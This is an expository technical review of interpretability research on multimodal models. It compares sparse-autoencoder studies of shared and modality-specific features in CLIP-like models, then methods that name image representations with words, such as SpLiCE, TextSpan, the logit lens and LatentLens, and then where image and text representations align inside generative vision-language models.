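Removing the unimodal features barely reduces recall in five of the six models, which supports Dhimoïla and colleagues' conclusion that bimodal features account for all of the alignment between images and text. In CLIP ViT-B/32, however, recall falls by 0.125, so some of its unimodal features must help to match images with captions. The Bridge Score is also less clear-cut evidence, since pairs of unimodal features account for 40% of it in SigLIP2.

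The type of SAE also affects this result. On CLIP ViT-B/32, removing the unimodal features of a TopK or BatchTopK SAE lowered the score by only about 0.05, even though neither had the reward. Adding the reward to a matching-pursuit SAE makes its unimodal features matter less, but on this model, using a TopK or BatchTopK SAE instead reduces their importance more.

The unimodal features with the most energy help explain the modality gap. They are in effect slight variations of a single marker for one modality. Their average pairwise cosine similarity is above 0.9, and no two are ever active together. Their combined frequency is about 0.5, as we would expect if nearly every input in that modality activated exactly one of them.

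Removing such a marker needn't affect retrieval. If the image-only and text-only parts of the vectors are at right angles to each other and to the shared parts, deleting them doesn't change any score, at least before rescaling. The loss of recall in CLIP ViT-B/32 suggests that its unimodal features don't meet this condition.

The division is also useful for editing. To search for a blue version of a red shoe, one can add the vector for "is not red but blue" to the photograph's vector. The sum normally doesn't resemble an image vector, because the text vector includes a component that marks it as text. In SigLIP2, a simple classifier could tell such sums from real image vectors 99% of the time. When Dhimoïla and colleagues added only the bimodal part of the text vector, the classifier's accuracy fell to 61% (chance is 50%). Retrieval on a fashion dataset improved slightly, from 0.787 to 0.798.

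### Separate dictionaries for images and text

A shared SAE has only one direction per feature, so it can't show whether a concept has a different direction in each modality. Lee and colleagues therefore trained one SAE on image vectors and another on text vectors. They measured how strongly the activations of each image feature and each text feature correlate across matching image-text pairs. A high correlation suggests that the two features stand for the same concept, even if their directions differ.

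The two baseball features in CLIP have a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) of 0.42. A pair for policemen has a distance of 0.50. Across CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, pairs with a higher correlation tend to point in more similar directions, but the distances don't approach zero even for correlations above 0.8. The same pattern appears in the larger versions of these models.

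Lee and colleagues suggest this may happen because training pulls a concept's image and text directions together in proportion to how often and how strongly the concept is active. The two directions may therefore end up well aligned for common concepts but further apart for rare ones.

However, part of the distance may come from the SAEs. When Papadimitriou and colleagues retrained an SAE on the same vectors, the most-used features differed by an average distance of only 0.08 between runs, but the less-used ones hardly matched. Without the same measurement within one modality, we can't easily tell how much of a distance is due to the difference between images and text.

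Matching features by correlation can also pair different concepts that occur together. An image feature for baseball fields and a text feature for baseball players would often be active on the same image-text pairs, but we would expect their directions to differ even if both features came from one modality.

Their paper also proves that any modality gap implies a difference in direction for at least one concept, but the proof assumes that a photograph and its caption have exactly the same concepts with the same strengths. Under that assumption, only the directions can explain why their vectors differ. In reality, the photograph usually contains things that the caption leaves out.

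After training the two SAEs, Lee and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching of image and text features with the highest total correlation. They then renumber the text features, without changing any directions, so that matching features have the same position in both codes.

They compared the result with shared SAEs on CLIP ViT-B/32, using the same total number of parameters. For retrieval, they ranked MS COCO captions by how similar their sparse codes were to the image's code.

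| Method | Reconstruction error | Image-to-text Recall@1 | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| Shared SAE with Iso-Energy reward | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared SAE with group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate SAEs, matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

The matched SAEs more than double the recall of the best alternative without any loss in reconstruction, and they are also better at steering. For each of 80 kinds of object, Lee and colleagues found the text feature most closely tied to captions that mention it, then added the direction of the matching image feature to the vectors of pictures without the object. This brought the vectors closer to those of pictures with the object than the other methods did.

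The advantage isn't universal, though. On OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, recall was 27.4% for the matched SAEs, 27.1% with the Iso-Energy reward and 26.5% for a plain shared SAE. These differences are too small to rank the methods, given the variation between runs. The group-sparse penalty gave better zero-shot accuracy in six of the seven set-ups tested.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from keeping two directions. An ordinary shared SAE often has separate image and text features for a concept too, so researchers could match and renumber its features in the same way, but the comparison doesn't include this. If it worked equally well, the improvement would come from the matching and not from training separate SAEs.

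### What merging two directions costs

Lee and colleagues also show why a shared SAE may have to choose between accurate reconstruction and similar codes. Take one concept with the image direction $\phi$ and the text direction $\psi$, both of length one and with a cosine similarity of $\rho=0.5$. With two features, the SAE can rebuild both exactly. If it has to use one, the best choice is the direction halfway between them:

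$$m=\frac{\phi+\psi}{\lVert\phi+\psi\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between $m$ and either $\phi$ or $\psi$ is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}\approx0.87$. The best reconstruction of either vector from $m$ is therefore $0.87\,m$, which captures $0.87^2\approx75\%$ of the vector's energy and loses 25%. For the baseball pair, with a similarity of 0.58, the loss would be 21%.

A reward for similar codes can make this loss worthwhile. In their simplified version of the Iso-Energy loss, the reward is $\lambda$ times the product of the two activations. Two separate features have no reconstruction error and earn no reward, so their total loss is 0. The merged feature has an error of 0.25 for each modality and an activation of 0.87 in both, so its total loss is:

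$$0.25+0.25-\lambda\cdot0.87\cdot0.87=0.5-0.75\lambda$$

Merging is better when this is below zero, which happens when $\lambda$ exceeds 2/3. The group-sparse penalty has a similar threshold, at about 0.65 for activations of strength 1. Above about 1.22, the penalty is so strong that the optimal SAE doesn't represent the concept at all.

The threshold of 2/3 is not comparable with the weight of 0.0001 that Dhimoïla and colleagues use, because their reward depends on the cosine similarity of the codes, not on the raw activations. For a single active concept, merging raises this similarity from 0 to 1, so it improves the training objective when the weight exceeds the total reconstruction error of 0.5. If training averages the error over CLIP's 512 entries, the threshold falls to about 0.001, which is still ten times the weight they used. By this calculation, the reward would merge two directions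 only if their cosine similarity were above about 0.95.

So the reward seems too weak to force very different directions together, yet most features in the resulting SAEs are bimodal. A likely explanation is that the reward mainly affects which dictionary is learned among those that reconstruct the vectors about equally well. Matching pursuit probably makes more such dictionaries available because it selects features one at a time.

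Lee and colleagues got the 4.7% recall in the table by adding the Iso-Energy reward to a TopK SAE, whereas Dhimoïla and colleagues used matching pursuit. The reconstruction error barely changed, and recall varied so much between runs that the drop from 6.1% may be noise. The reward didn't help a TopK SAE on this model, but this is little evidence about the original method.

### Why the retrieval results differ

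The two groups also measure retrieval on different things. Dhimoïla and colleagues turn the codes back into vectors and compare those, while Lee and colleagues compare the codes directly. The similarity of two reconstructions depends on every pair of active features and on how similar their directions are. The similarity of two codes, before rescaling, counts only features with the same position:

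$$\sum_k a^I_k\,a^T_k$$

Suppose a photograph activates only the image feature for baseball and its caption activates only the text feature, each with strength 1. Their reconstructions have a similarity of 0.58, but their codes have a similarity of 0 because the two features have different positions in the code. Matching the features raises the similarity of the codes to 1 without changing the vectors.

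This is why separate SAEs can have the lowest reconstruction error in the table but a recall of 0.0% before matching. Low recall on codes can mean that the dictionary gives matching features different positions, even when the model connects the images and texts well. High recall on reconstructions doesn't show that a concept has only one feature.

Dhimoïla and colleagues look for the right match among 256 candidates, which is a fairly easy test, so their recall figures can't be compared directly with those of Lee and colleagues. The two groups also use different training data, one taking vectors from LAION and the other from Conceptual Captions.

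Still, the two sets of results are easier to reconcile side by side. The second column shows how much recall a plain matching-pursuit SAE loses without unimodal features. The other two columns show Recall@1 from sparse codes.

| Model | Recall lost | Shared SAE | Separate SAEs, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.224 | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.037 | 8.9% | 21.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.039 | 18.2% | 22.6% |
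| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.001 | 26.5% | 27.4% |

Whether a shared concept has one direction or two may well depend on the model. In CLIP ViT-B/32, unimodal features matter for retrieval and matching separate features helps a lot, but neither is true in OpenCLIP ViT-L/14. OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 doesn't fit the pattern, however, and four models are too few to establish a trend. Lee and colleagues' main results come from the model on which Dhimoïla and colleagues' account works least well.

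### One direction plus a remainder

The two accounts are also closer than they look because the same vectors can fit both. Let $s$ be the direction halfway between the image and text directions for baseball, and let $r$ be a direction at right angles to it. With a cosine similarity of 0.58, we can write:

$$\phi=0.89\,s+0.46\,r,\qquad\psi=0.89\,s-0.46\,r$$

We can describe a concept shared by images and text exactly either as two directions, $\phi$ and $\psi$, or as one shared direction $s$ with a remainder that differs between images and text. Dhimoïla and colleagues use artificial data in which a dictionary with shared features and one with separate features also produce identical vectors. They treat the shared dictionary as the true one when the directions are nearly identical, and the separate one when the directions are far apart. For a pair of directions like those for baseball, neither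 choice is obvious.

Which description is better depends on whether different concepts have the same remainder. Suppose a model represents 1,000 shared concepts. If they all have the same remainder, 1,000 shared directions and one modality marker are enough, which would support Dhimoïla and colleagues. If each has its own remainder, the model needs 2,000 directions however we describe them, which would support Lee and colleagues.

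The strong unimodal features that all point in nearly the same direction suggest a common marker. But each of the separate SAEs has its own offset, which can absorb a constant marker, yet matching features are still far apart. This suggests that at least part of the remainder varies between concepts, unless the distance comes from differences between the SAEs.

Several of the conclusions are therefore compatible. A shared SAE may split a concept into separate image and text features both because its training rewards only reconstruction, as Kaushik and colleagues argue, and because the concept's image and text directions differ, as Lee and colleagues argue. Removing unimodal features can leave retrieval almost intact if the shared parts of concepts contain enough information to find the right caption, even if some concepts also have parts specific to one modality.

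The results conflict more clearly on whether a split requires different directions. On artificial data from Lee and colleagues, a shared SAE did well when the image and text directions were identical. On data from Dhimoïla and colleagues, the plain SAE learned false unimodal features even though the directions were almost identical. But each of their vectors contained a strong unimodal feature, and their SAE used matching pursuit. A strong unimodal feature alone may therefore cause a split, so a split doesn't prove that the concept has two directions.

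Later work also addresses shared features, as the title of *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) indicates. *SAVERA* (2026), a method for connecting vision models with language models, uses one shared encoder but a separate decoder for each branch. A feature can therefore have the same position in every code but a different direction in each branch, so the method doesn't depend on whether a shared concept has one direction or two.

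A better test would include a baseline from within one modality. MS COCO has several captions for each photograph, so researchers could train one SAE on the first captions and another on the second, then match their features by correlation. If the matched directions differed as much as those for images and text, modality would explain little of the difference between image and text directions.

If the distances between images and text were clearly larger, the next step would be to subtract each text direction from its matching image direction and check how many directions are needed to account for the differences. One or a few would suggest a common marker, while hundreds would suggest separate directions for each concept. To rule out the other explanations, the experiment should use the same models, data and type of SAE throughout, and measure retrieval on both codes and reconstructions.

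Steering could then show whether the difference affects the model's behavior. After removing any common marker, researchers could add the image direction for baseball, the text direction or their average to the same photographs. If all three moved the photographs equally close to pictures of baseball, one direction would be enough for this purpose. If only the image direction worked well, a single shared feature would be missing something that the model uses.

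## Can words name what a model represents in an image?

An SAE's features come without names. Other methods start with words or phrases and look for the ones whose vectors best account for an image. The results are readable immediately, but they are accurate only if what the model represents has a close equivalent in words.

### An image as a weighted list of words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, rebuild CLIP's vector for an image from a few word vectors. These come from a dictionary of CLIP's own text vectors that is fixed in advance. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts SpLiCE with methods that learn their dictionary.

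The vocabulary contains the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a large web collection. Bhalla and colleagues removed near-duplicate terms, whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.9.

The next step is to subtract the average image vector from the image vector and the average term vector from each term vector, then rescale the results to length one. The modality gap makes the subtraction necessary. In the simplified example, every text vector ends in $-g$ and every image vector in $+g$. A sum of text vectors with positive weights therefore ends in a negative number and cannot equal an image vector. Subtracting the averages sets both final entries to zero, at least if the gap is the same for all inputs.

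SpLiCE then solves:

$$\min_{w\geq 0}\ \lVert Cw-z\rVert^2+2\lambda\sum_k w_k$$

Here $z$ is the centred image vector, the columns of $C$ are the centred term vectors, and $w_k$ is the weight of term $k$. The first part measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises weight, so a larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter list of terms. Bhalla and colleagues chose values of $\lambda$ that leave between 5 and 20 terms. To get back to a CLIP vector, they add the average image vector to the weighted sum and rescale the result.

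They rule out negative weights because these would be hard to interpret. CLIP doesn't place opposites in opposite directions, so a negative weight on "day" wouldn't mean "night". Across 71 pairs of opposites, the average cosine similarity was 0.72, or 0.14 after centring.

### What the list leaves out

Suppose we run the photograph of the red bus through SpLiCE with $\lambda=0.25$. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all the relevant directions are at right angles. The weight of each term is then its similarity to the photograph minus $\lambda$, or zero if that is negative. The similarities here are invented:

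| Content | Similarity to the photograph | Weight in the list |
|---|---|---|
| "bus" | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| "red" | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| "wet street" | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| "reflection" | 0.15 | 0 |
| Grain of the asphalt (no term) | 0.54 | none |

The list reads "bus, red, wet street", which is a fair caption. It omits the reflections because they are too weak. It also omits the grain of the asphalt, the second-largest part of the vector, because the vocabulary has no term for it. "Bus" is 3.5 times as strong as "wet street" in the list, but only 1.7 times as strong in the photograph's vector. The list also doesn't show what is red, so it would fit a grey bus beside a red phone box just as well.

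Real term vectors overlap, so one term can stand in for several. SpLiCE selects mostly nouns, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that "lemon" may already cover "yellow" and "fruit". If "yellow" is missing from a list, that is therefore weak evidence that CLIP did not represent the colour.

Replacing CLIP's vector with a list of words can work well. For ImageNet's pictures of curly-coated retrievers, the main terms were "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". For pictures of kimonos, "doll" was among the top seven terms, although all the pictures showed real people. The SpLiCE paper attributes this to a bias in CLIP or in the captions it learned from. A SpLiCE list describes CLIP's vector, so it can include things that aren't in the picture.

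### How much accuracy the list preserves

Bhalla and colleagues replaced CLIP's image vectors with reconstructions from 20 to 35 terms and repeated zero-shot classification:

| Dataset | Original vectors | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 90% | 86% |
| SUN397 | 67% | 66% |
| STL10 | 96% | 96% |
| VOC 2007 | 92% | 83% |

With 512 terms, SpLiCE matched CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet (55.2%). But this CLIP model's vectors have only 512 entries, so a list of 512 terms is no shorter than the vector it describes.

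With short lists, ImageNet is harder because many of its classes are animals, such as the red-breasted merganser, that are hard to describe with a one- or two-word term. Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy significantly. This is sensible, but it makes the method less task-agnostic because the vocabulary now contains the answers.

The reconstructions are much less accurate as vectors. Their cosine similarity to the originals was often no higher than when random directions replaced the words. Bhalla and colleagues believe the missing part is non-semantic "noise", and elsewhere they give camera orientation and lighting as examples of non-semantic content. Yet their lists include "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw", so CLIP represents at least some of this content, and words can name it.

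Any part of the image vector at right angles to the class-name vectors has no effect on zero-shot classification, so high accuracy doesn't show whether the part SpLiCE leaves out is noise. For example, SpLiCE could lose all information about the grain of the asphalt and still classify every image correctly.

The reconstruction may also be poor because images and text represent the same concept differently. Lee and colleagues found a similarity of 0.58 between the image and text directions for baseball, so the text direction alone can capture at most $0.58^2\approx34\%$ of the image direction's energy. If this is typical, a list can name every concept correctly and still rebuild the vector badly.

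SpLiCE's terms are nevertheless useful for finding and editing content. In CIFAR-100's "woman" class, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common terms, and a manual check found that at least 70 of the 600 pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. On photographs of celebrities, deleting the terms for glasses lowered accuracy at detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%.

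### Describing parts of the network

Text can also describe what a single component of a model adds to an image vector. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the fact that a vision transformer's output is a sum of contributions from its layers. Attention heads in the last four layers account for most of that output. Each head's contribution is a vector in the joint embedding space, so it can be compared with text.

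Their algorithm, TextSpan, starts with a head's contributions $c_1,\dots,c_K$ to $K$ images and a pool of 3,498 descriptions written by ChatGPT. It picks the description $t$ for which the products $c_i\cdot t$ vary most between images. It then removes that direction from every contribution:

$$c_i \leftarrow c_i-\frac{c_i\cdot t}{t\cdot t}\,t$$

and from the remaining descriptions, so that the next pick isn't just a synonym. The cycle repeats until the head has, for example, 60 descriptions.

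Many heads specialised. In CLIP ViT-L/14, one head's descriptions were about colours, and other heads' descriptions were about shapes, numbers of objects or textures such as houndstooth and quilted fabric. When Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each head's contribution that its 60 descriptions could express, and replaced everything else with averages, ImageNet accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the full model.

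They also tested the labels on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto misleading backgrounds. Removing the heads labelled as responding to places raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. The best of five random removals reached 57.7%. The gain was much smaller for the larger ViT-H/14, from 37.2% to 43.3%.

Not every head had a clear role. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the head may have no coherent role, it may only make sense together with other heads, or the pool may lack the right descriptions. The third is a real concern because they added more descriptions of patterns they had already noticed, such as colours, so a head for a property nobody noticed was less likely to get a clear label. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) later applied TextSpan to more models and reports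 lower "entanglement scores" for larger ones, at about 0.35 for two versions of ViT-L/14 and between 0.44 and 0.54 for smaller models.

Neurons are harder to describe because they add almost nothing to the output directly, and when researchers switch one off, others often make up for it. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore measured what each neuron adds to the output by way of later attention heads. This effect was significant for less than 2% of images. It also lay mostly along one direction $r$, which they wrote as a sparse sum of text vectors:

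$$r\approx\sum_j\gamma_j t_j$$

Unlike SpLiCE's weights, $\gamma_j$ can be negative. They did this with two pools, one of descriptions based on ImageNet classes and one of common words. Comparing the two shows how much the description depends on the vocabulary:

| Neuron | Some top descriptions | Some top words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Falling snowflakes; a person in extreme weather | "snowy"; "frost" |
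| 2914 | A stretch limousine; a suit with pinstripes; a bullmastiff's neck folds | "motorhome"; "yacht"; "cirrus" |

The label for neuron 4 hardly changes. For neuron 2914, vehicles appear in both labels, but pinstripes and neck folds each appear in only one. The word "cirrus" could mean a cloud or a make of aircraft.

There is some evidence that such mixed descriptions reflect the network and aren't just accidents of the vocabulary. Gandelsman and colleagues generated images containing concepts that share a neuron with the wrong class, and CLIP often misclassified these images.

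### Reading words at image patches

A generative vision-language model has no joint embedding space of the kind CLIP has, but it does have an output vocabulary. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020, applies that vocabulary to vectors inside the network. For the hidden vector $h$ at an image patch, the probability of token $v$ is:

$$p(v\mid h)=\frac{\exp(u_v\cdot h)}{\sum_{v'}\exp(u_{v'}\cdot h)}$$

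where $u_v$ is the vector that the model's last step uses to score token $v$. Normally the model does this only at the final layer, to choose the next word. If "bus" scores highest at a patch, researchers take it as a description of that patch. As *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out, patches can't draw on the question that follows them, so the result depends only on the image.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, tried this on LLaVA-1.5 with 170 photographs from MS COCO. For each photograph, they picked the layer where the most patches of an object gave the object's name. On average, 23.7% of the object's patches did so, at layer 25.7 of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the average was only 6.5%, at layer 25.1 of 29. Using the same layer for every photograph would give lower percentages.

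However, the count misses descriptions that are more specific than the object's name. On a patterned sweater, some patches gave "diam" (the start of "diamond") and "cross". Other words were harder to explain, such as numbers that appeared at background patches in a picture of apples, possibly as a count. Replacing the vectors at those patches didn't change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared. Neo and colleagues think the numbers may be artefacts of the language model.

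A separate experiment confirms that the patches carry information about the object. When Neo and colleagues replaced the input vectors of an object's patches and their neighbours (33 of 576 on average) with an average vector, LLaVA-1.5 stopped mentioning 72% of the objects it had named before. Replacing 40 random patches had this effect for only 2%. The experiment removed everything at those patches, so it doesn't show that the model uses the words that the logit lens finds.

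Later work has found the same pattern across layers. In an example from *Encoded but Unused*, image patches on a plate give the words "plate", "white" and "round", but only from the middle layers onwards. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) applies the method earlier, using the output vocabulary to read layers of the image encoder itself.

### Comparing patches with words in context

*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) argues that image patches can have verbal meaning in early layers, but that the logit lens misses it because it compares the patches with the wrong vectors. The logit lens uses vectors from the output vocabulary, which suit the last layers, where the model is about to produce a word.

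LatentLens compares image patches with words in context. Krojer and colleagues ran about three million short image descriptions from the Visual Genome collection through the language model. They stored vectors for the words at eight layers, keeping at most 20 per token at each layer. For each image patch, LatentLens finds the five stored vectors from any layer with the highest cosine similarity to the patch, and returns their words along with the phrases they appeared in. For a patch on a church tower, it returned "large tower with clocks".

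They compared three methods on 15 models. GPT-5 looked at each patch and the five words and judged whether at least one word fitted:

| Method | Compares the patch with | Patches with a fitting word |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Output vocabulary | 24% |
| EmbeddingLens | Input vocabulary | 32% |
| LatentLens | Words in context | 68% |

The standard is lenient, since a word counts even if it names a related idea or something elsewhere in the picture. Most matches, though, named something visible in the patch. GPT-5 agreed with human raters in 84% of 1,020 cases. The rate of chance matches seems low, since only about 12% of patches had a fitting word in a model whose connector between image encoder and language model had barely begun training.

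The gain varies between models. LatentLens found fitting words for 55% to 62% of patches in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, but for only 33% to 35% in the larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Part of the gain may come from better candidate words. Visual Genome consists of picture descriptions, and LatentLens completes word fragments. The logit lens often returns fragments and punctuation. Restricting all three methods to the same complete words would show how much the context contributes.

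When an image contains printed text, the logit lens can give a likely next word instead of the printed one. At a patch where LatentLens found the printed word "couch", the logit lens gave "potato". Krojer and colleagues also tried Tuned Lens, which applies a learned correction for each layer before using the output vocabulary. It slightly raised the share of fitting words in one of four models and lowered it in the other three.

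Patches entering the language model were usually closest to word vectors from its middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16. This helps explain why the input and output vocabularies both do poorly in early layers.

*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (September 2026) introduces a "verbalization lens" and reports that its scores from a language-model judge match or beat those of LatentLens in all the models tested. The comparison skipped blank tokens, which made up a small share of LatentLens's nearest neighbours.

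### When there is no word for it

All these methods rank candidates, so they always return a top match, even when no candidate fits. If a patch shows an unfamiliar weave that has no name, LatentLens will still return five words, perhaps including "basket". The similarity scores can help identify poor matches to some extent. Krojer and colleagues found that in several of their models, the best matches fell into two groups, with similarities of about 0.15 to 0.2 and 0.35 to 0.4. They suggest that the lower group may consist of background and other patches with little meaning, but it could also include patches whose content is hard to name.

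Words for shapes and textures made up less than 1% of the words LatentLens found, while nouns made up nearly half. The descriptions are a more likely reason for the few texture words than the models, because Gandelsman and colleagues found a head in CLIP that specialises in textures, and some of the image-dominant features that Yan and colleagues found respond to patterns that captions rarely describe. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the many nouns may reflect Visual Genome, and suggest using specialised collections of text for subjects it covers badly. They also tried generating new descriptions to match a given patch.

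A reading can also fail because of how the method handles the vectors, even when they contain the information. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), the logit lens at first gave commas and words like "a" and "in" at image patches. After a component common to text vectors was removed, the same patches gave "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

Another experiment by Krojer and colleagues suggests that some image representations lack a good verbal equivalent. They trained the connector between a CLIP image encoder and a language model only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture. The share of patches with a fitting word fell from 72% to 38%, leaving a few generic words such as "upper" and "background". The encoder and language model were both frozen, so the match between patches and words in the original model must come partly from training on captions. Two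 training runs on the same captioning task shared only half of their top five words on average, although the words were similar in meaning.

Larger vocabularies can supply missing names, but they also make it more likely that some word will be close to a vector by accident. For SpLiCE, a better test would be to subtract the reconstruction from the original vector and study the remainder. If the remainders still grouped pictures of the same unnamed texture together, the vocabulary would have left out something meaningful. If the remainders formed no groups that people could recognise, Bhalla and colleagues' explanation that the missing part is noise would be more convincing.

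## Where do image and text meet inside a model that generates text?

Methods for a joint embedding space compare one vector for the photograph of the bus with one vector for its caption. A generative vision-language model keeps a separate vector, or hidden state, for every position in the sequence at every layer, so it has no single pair to compare. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) built a small model in which a picture takes up 256 positions at each of 26 layers, for a total of 6,656 vectors.

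To compute a measure such as the Modality Dominance Score, researchers first have to combine a feature's activations across positions, and the method they use can decide the result. Suppose a "bus" feature is active with strength 1 at 20 of the 256 image positions and at one of the seven words in "a red bus on a wet street". The image accounts for 95% of the total if we add up the activations, 35% if we average them over the positions in each modality, and 50% if we take the highest activation in each. Depending on the method, the same feature could count as an image feature, a text feature or a shared one.

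Training doesn't make the vectors comparable either, because a generative model's loss only rewards predicting the right next word. The patches showing the bus have to carry information that later positions can use, but their vectors don't have to resemble the vector at the word "bus". The last layers also turn the vector at "bus" into a prediction of the next word.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

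Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that a model trained on several kinds of data maps inputs with the same meaning to similar vectors in its middle layers, whether they are English, Chinese, code, images or sound. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain combines information from specialised areas, such as those for sight and hearing.

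For an image $I$, its caption $T$ and an unrelated caption $U$, the hypothesis predicts:

$$\cos\left(h_\ell(I),h_\ell(T)\right)>\cos\left(h_\ell(I),h_\ell(U)\right)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$. Wu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 captioned photographs from MS COCO with two models, LLaVA and Chameleon. Matching pairs were more similar than mismatched ones. The same was true of 1,000 sound clips and labels such as "duck quacking" in SALMONN, a model for audio and text.

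This is a fairly weak test. CLIP would pass it despite its modality gap, because the gap can lower the similarity of matching and mismatched pairs alike. The result shows that the model arranges images and texts by meaning to some extent, but images could still lie in a separate region from texts.

LLaVA's image vectors also come from CLIP, so some of the similarity may be left over from CLIP's training. Chameleon is better evidence because its developers trained it on images and text together from the start.

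In a second test, Wu and colleagues gave LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black images and applied the logit lens. In the intermediate layers, the closest output word was the name of the colour at most a little over 20% of the time. That is far above chance for a whole vocabulary, but most patches were closest to some other word, even in these single-colour images.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether Chameleon uses this similarity. They showed it an image with two colours, replaced the hidden states at the patches of one colour with a vector computed from words (the output vector for a new colour minus the one for the old colour), and asked which colours were in the image. Showing two colours guards against a simple bias towards the inserted word, since only one colour in the answer should change. They report that interventions of this kind reliably changed the answers, but for images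 they tried only 48 combinations of four plain colours.

### Reading images with features learned from text

A stricter test is whether features that a model learned from text can also describe its image vectors. To test this, Venhoff and colleagues connected a CLIP image encoder to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model from Google, and trained only the linear layer between them. Because the language model never changed, they could use Gemma Scope, a published collection of SAEs trained on the same model's text vectors at every layer.

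At each layer, they measured the SAE's average squared reconstruction error at the image positions and the share of the dictionary's features that were active. If an image vector consists of text features, the SAE should reconstruct it with a small error using only a few of them. They also took each image's three most active features at each layer, leaving out very common ones, and asked GPT-4o whether the description of any of them strongly matched something in the picture.

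All three measures levelled off around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image representations are fully mapped onto the language model's features from about that layer on, but not before it.

The first two measures may partly reflect the length of the vectors. If the SAE captures the same share of two vectors and one is twice as long, the squared error for the longer one is four times as large. A longer vector can also push more features over a fixed threshold. The match with descriptions is harder to explain by length, although requiring only one of three features to match is a lenient standard.

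*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurements with more models and found the same late alignment in the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, but not in Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. In the LLaMA-based model, image vectors had a high reconstruction error and activated many features at every layer, and the descriptions of the top features rarely matched the picture. Late alignment is therefore not common to all these models. The connecting layer had still learned to produce vectors that LLaMA could use to write captions and answers, so image vectors may not need to resemble text to be useful.

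The connecting layer can also learn to produce text-like vectors if training rewards it. The method by Kravets and colleagues, called VISTA, adds the text SAE's reconstruction error to the usual loss for predicting words:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{words}}+\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}\left\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_\ell(v^\ell)-v^\ell\right\rVert^2$$

where $v^\ell$ is an image vector at layer $\ell$ and $M$ is a chosen set of layers. With this loss, the image vectors matched text vectors in error and sparsity from the first layer in all the language models tested. That is unsurprising, since the loss asks for low error. More tellingly, the rate of matching descriptions also roughly tripled for Gemma-2-2b with an image encoder called DINOv2, and no term in the loss refers to descriptions. Performance on standard benchmarks mostly fell slightly for the smallest model, but improved on most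 benchmarks for LLaMA. So at least for LLaMA, late or missing alignment seems to be a product of ordinary training and not something that image understanding requires.

### Which layer depends on the comparison

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, compared image and text vectors directly. They wrote a text version of each image, such as a list of the objects in it. For the vector at each image position, they found the most similar text vector at the same layer, then averaged these similarities. The average rose slowly and became high only in later layers. The table lists this result with others on the same question, including some from studies that described image patches with words.

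| Study | Model | Compared image vectors with | Where they matched best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | LLaVA | Output vectors of colour words | Intermediate layers |
| Neo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | Output vectors of object names | Around layer 26 of 33 |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Gemma-2-2b with CLIP | Text features of the same layer | From about layer 18 of 26 |
| Kravets and colleagues | Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) | Text features of the same layer | Final layers |
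| Kravets and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Text features of the same layer | No layer |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Qwen2-VL, Pixtral, Gemma 3 | Text vectors of the same layer | Later layers |

Using LatentLens, Krojer and colleagues found fitting words for image patches from the early layers on, which seems to contradict this. But the best matches for early patches often came from the middle layers. If an image vector at layer 1 resembles a text vector from layer 10, an SAE trained only on text from layer 1 will do badly on it, and the image vector will look misaligned even though it already has a verbal meaning.

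Researchers could test this explanation by applying the text SAE from every layer to the image vectors from every layer. If the SAE from layer 10 described image vectors at layer 1 well, the main difference between the two modalities would be the layer at which similar features appear. If no text SAE described them well, the early image vectors would contain something that the text features don't capture.

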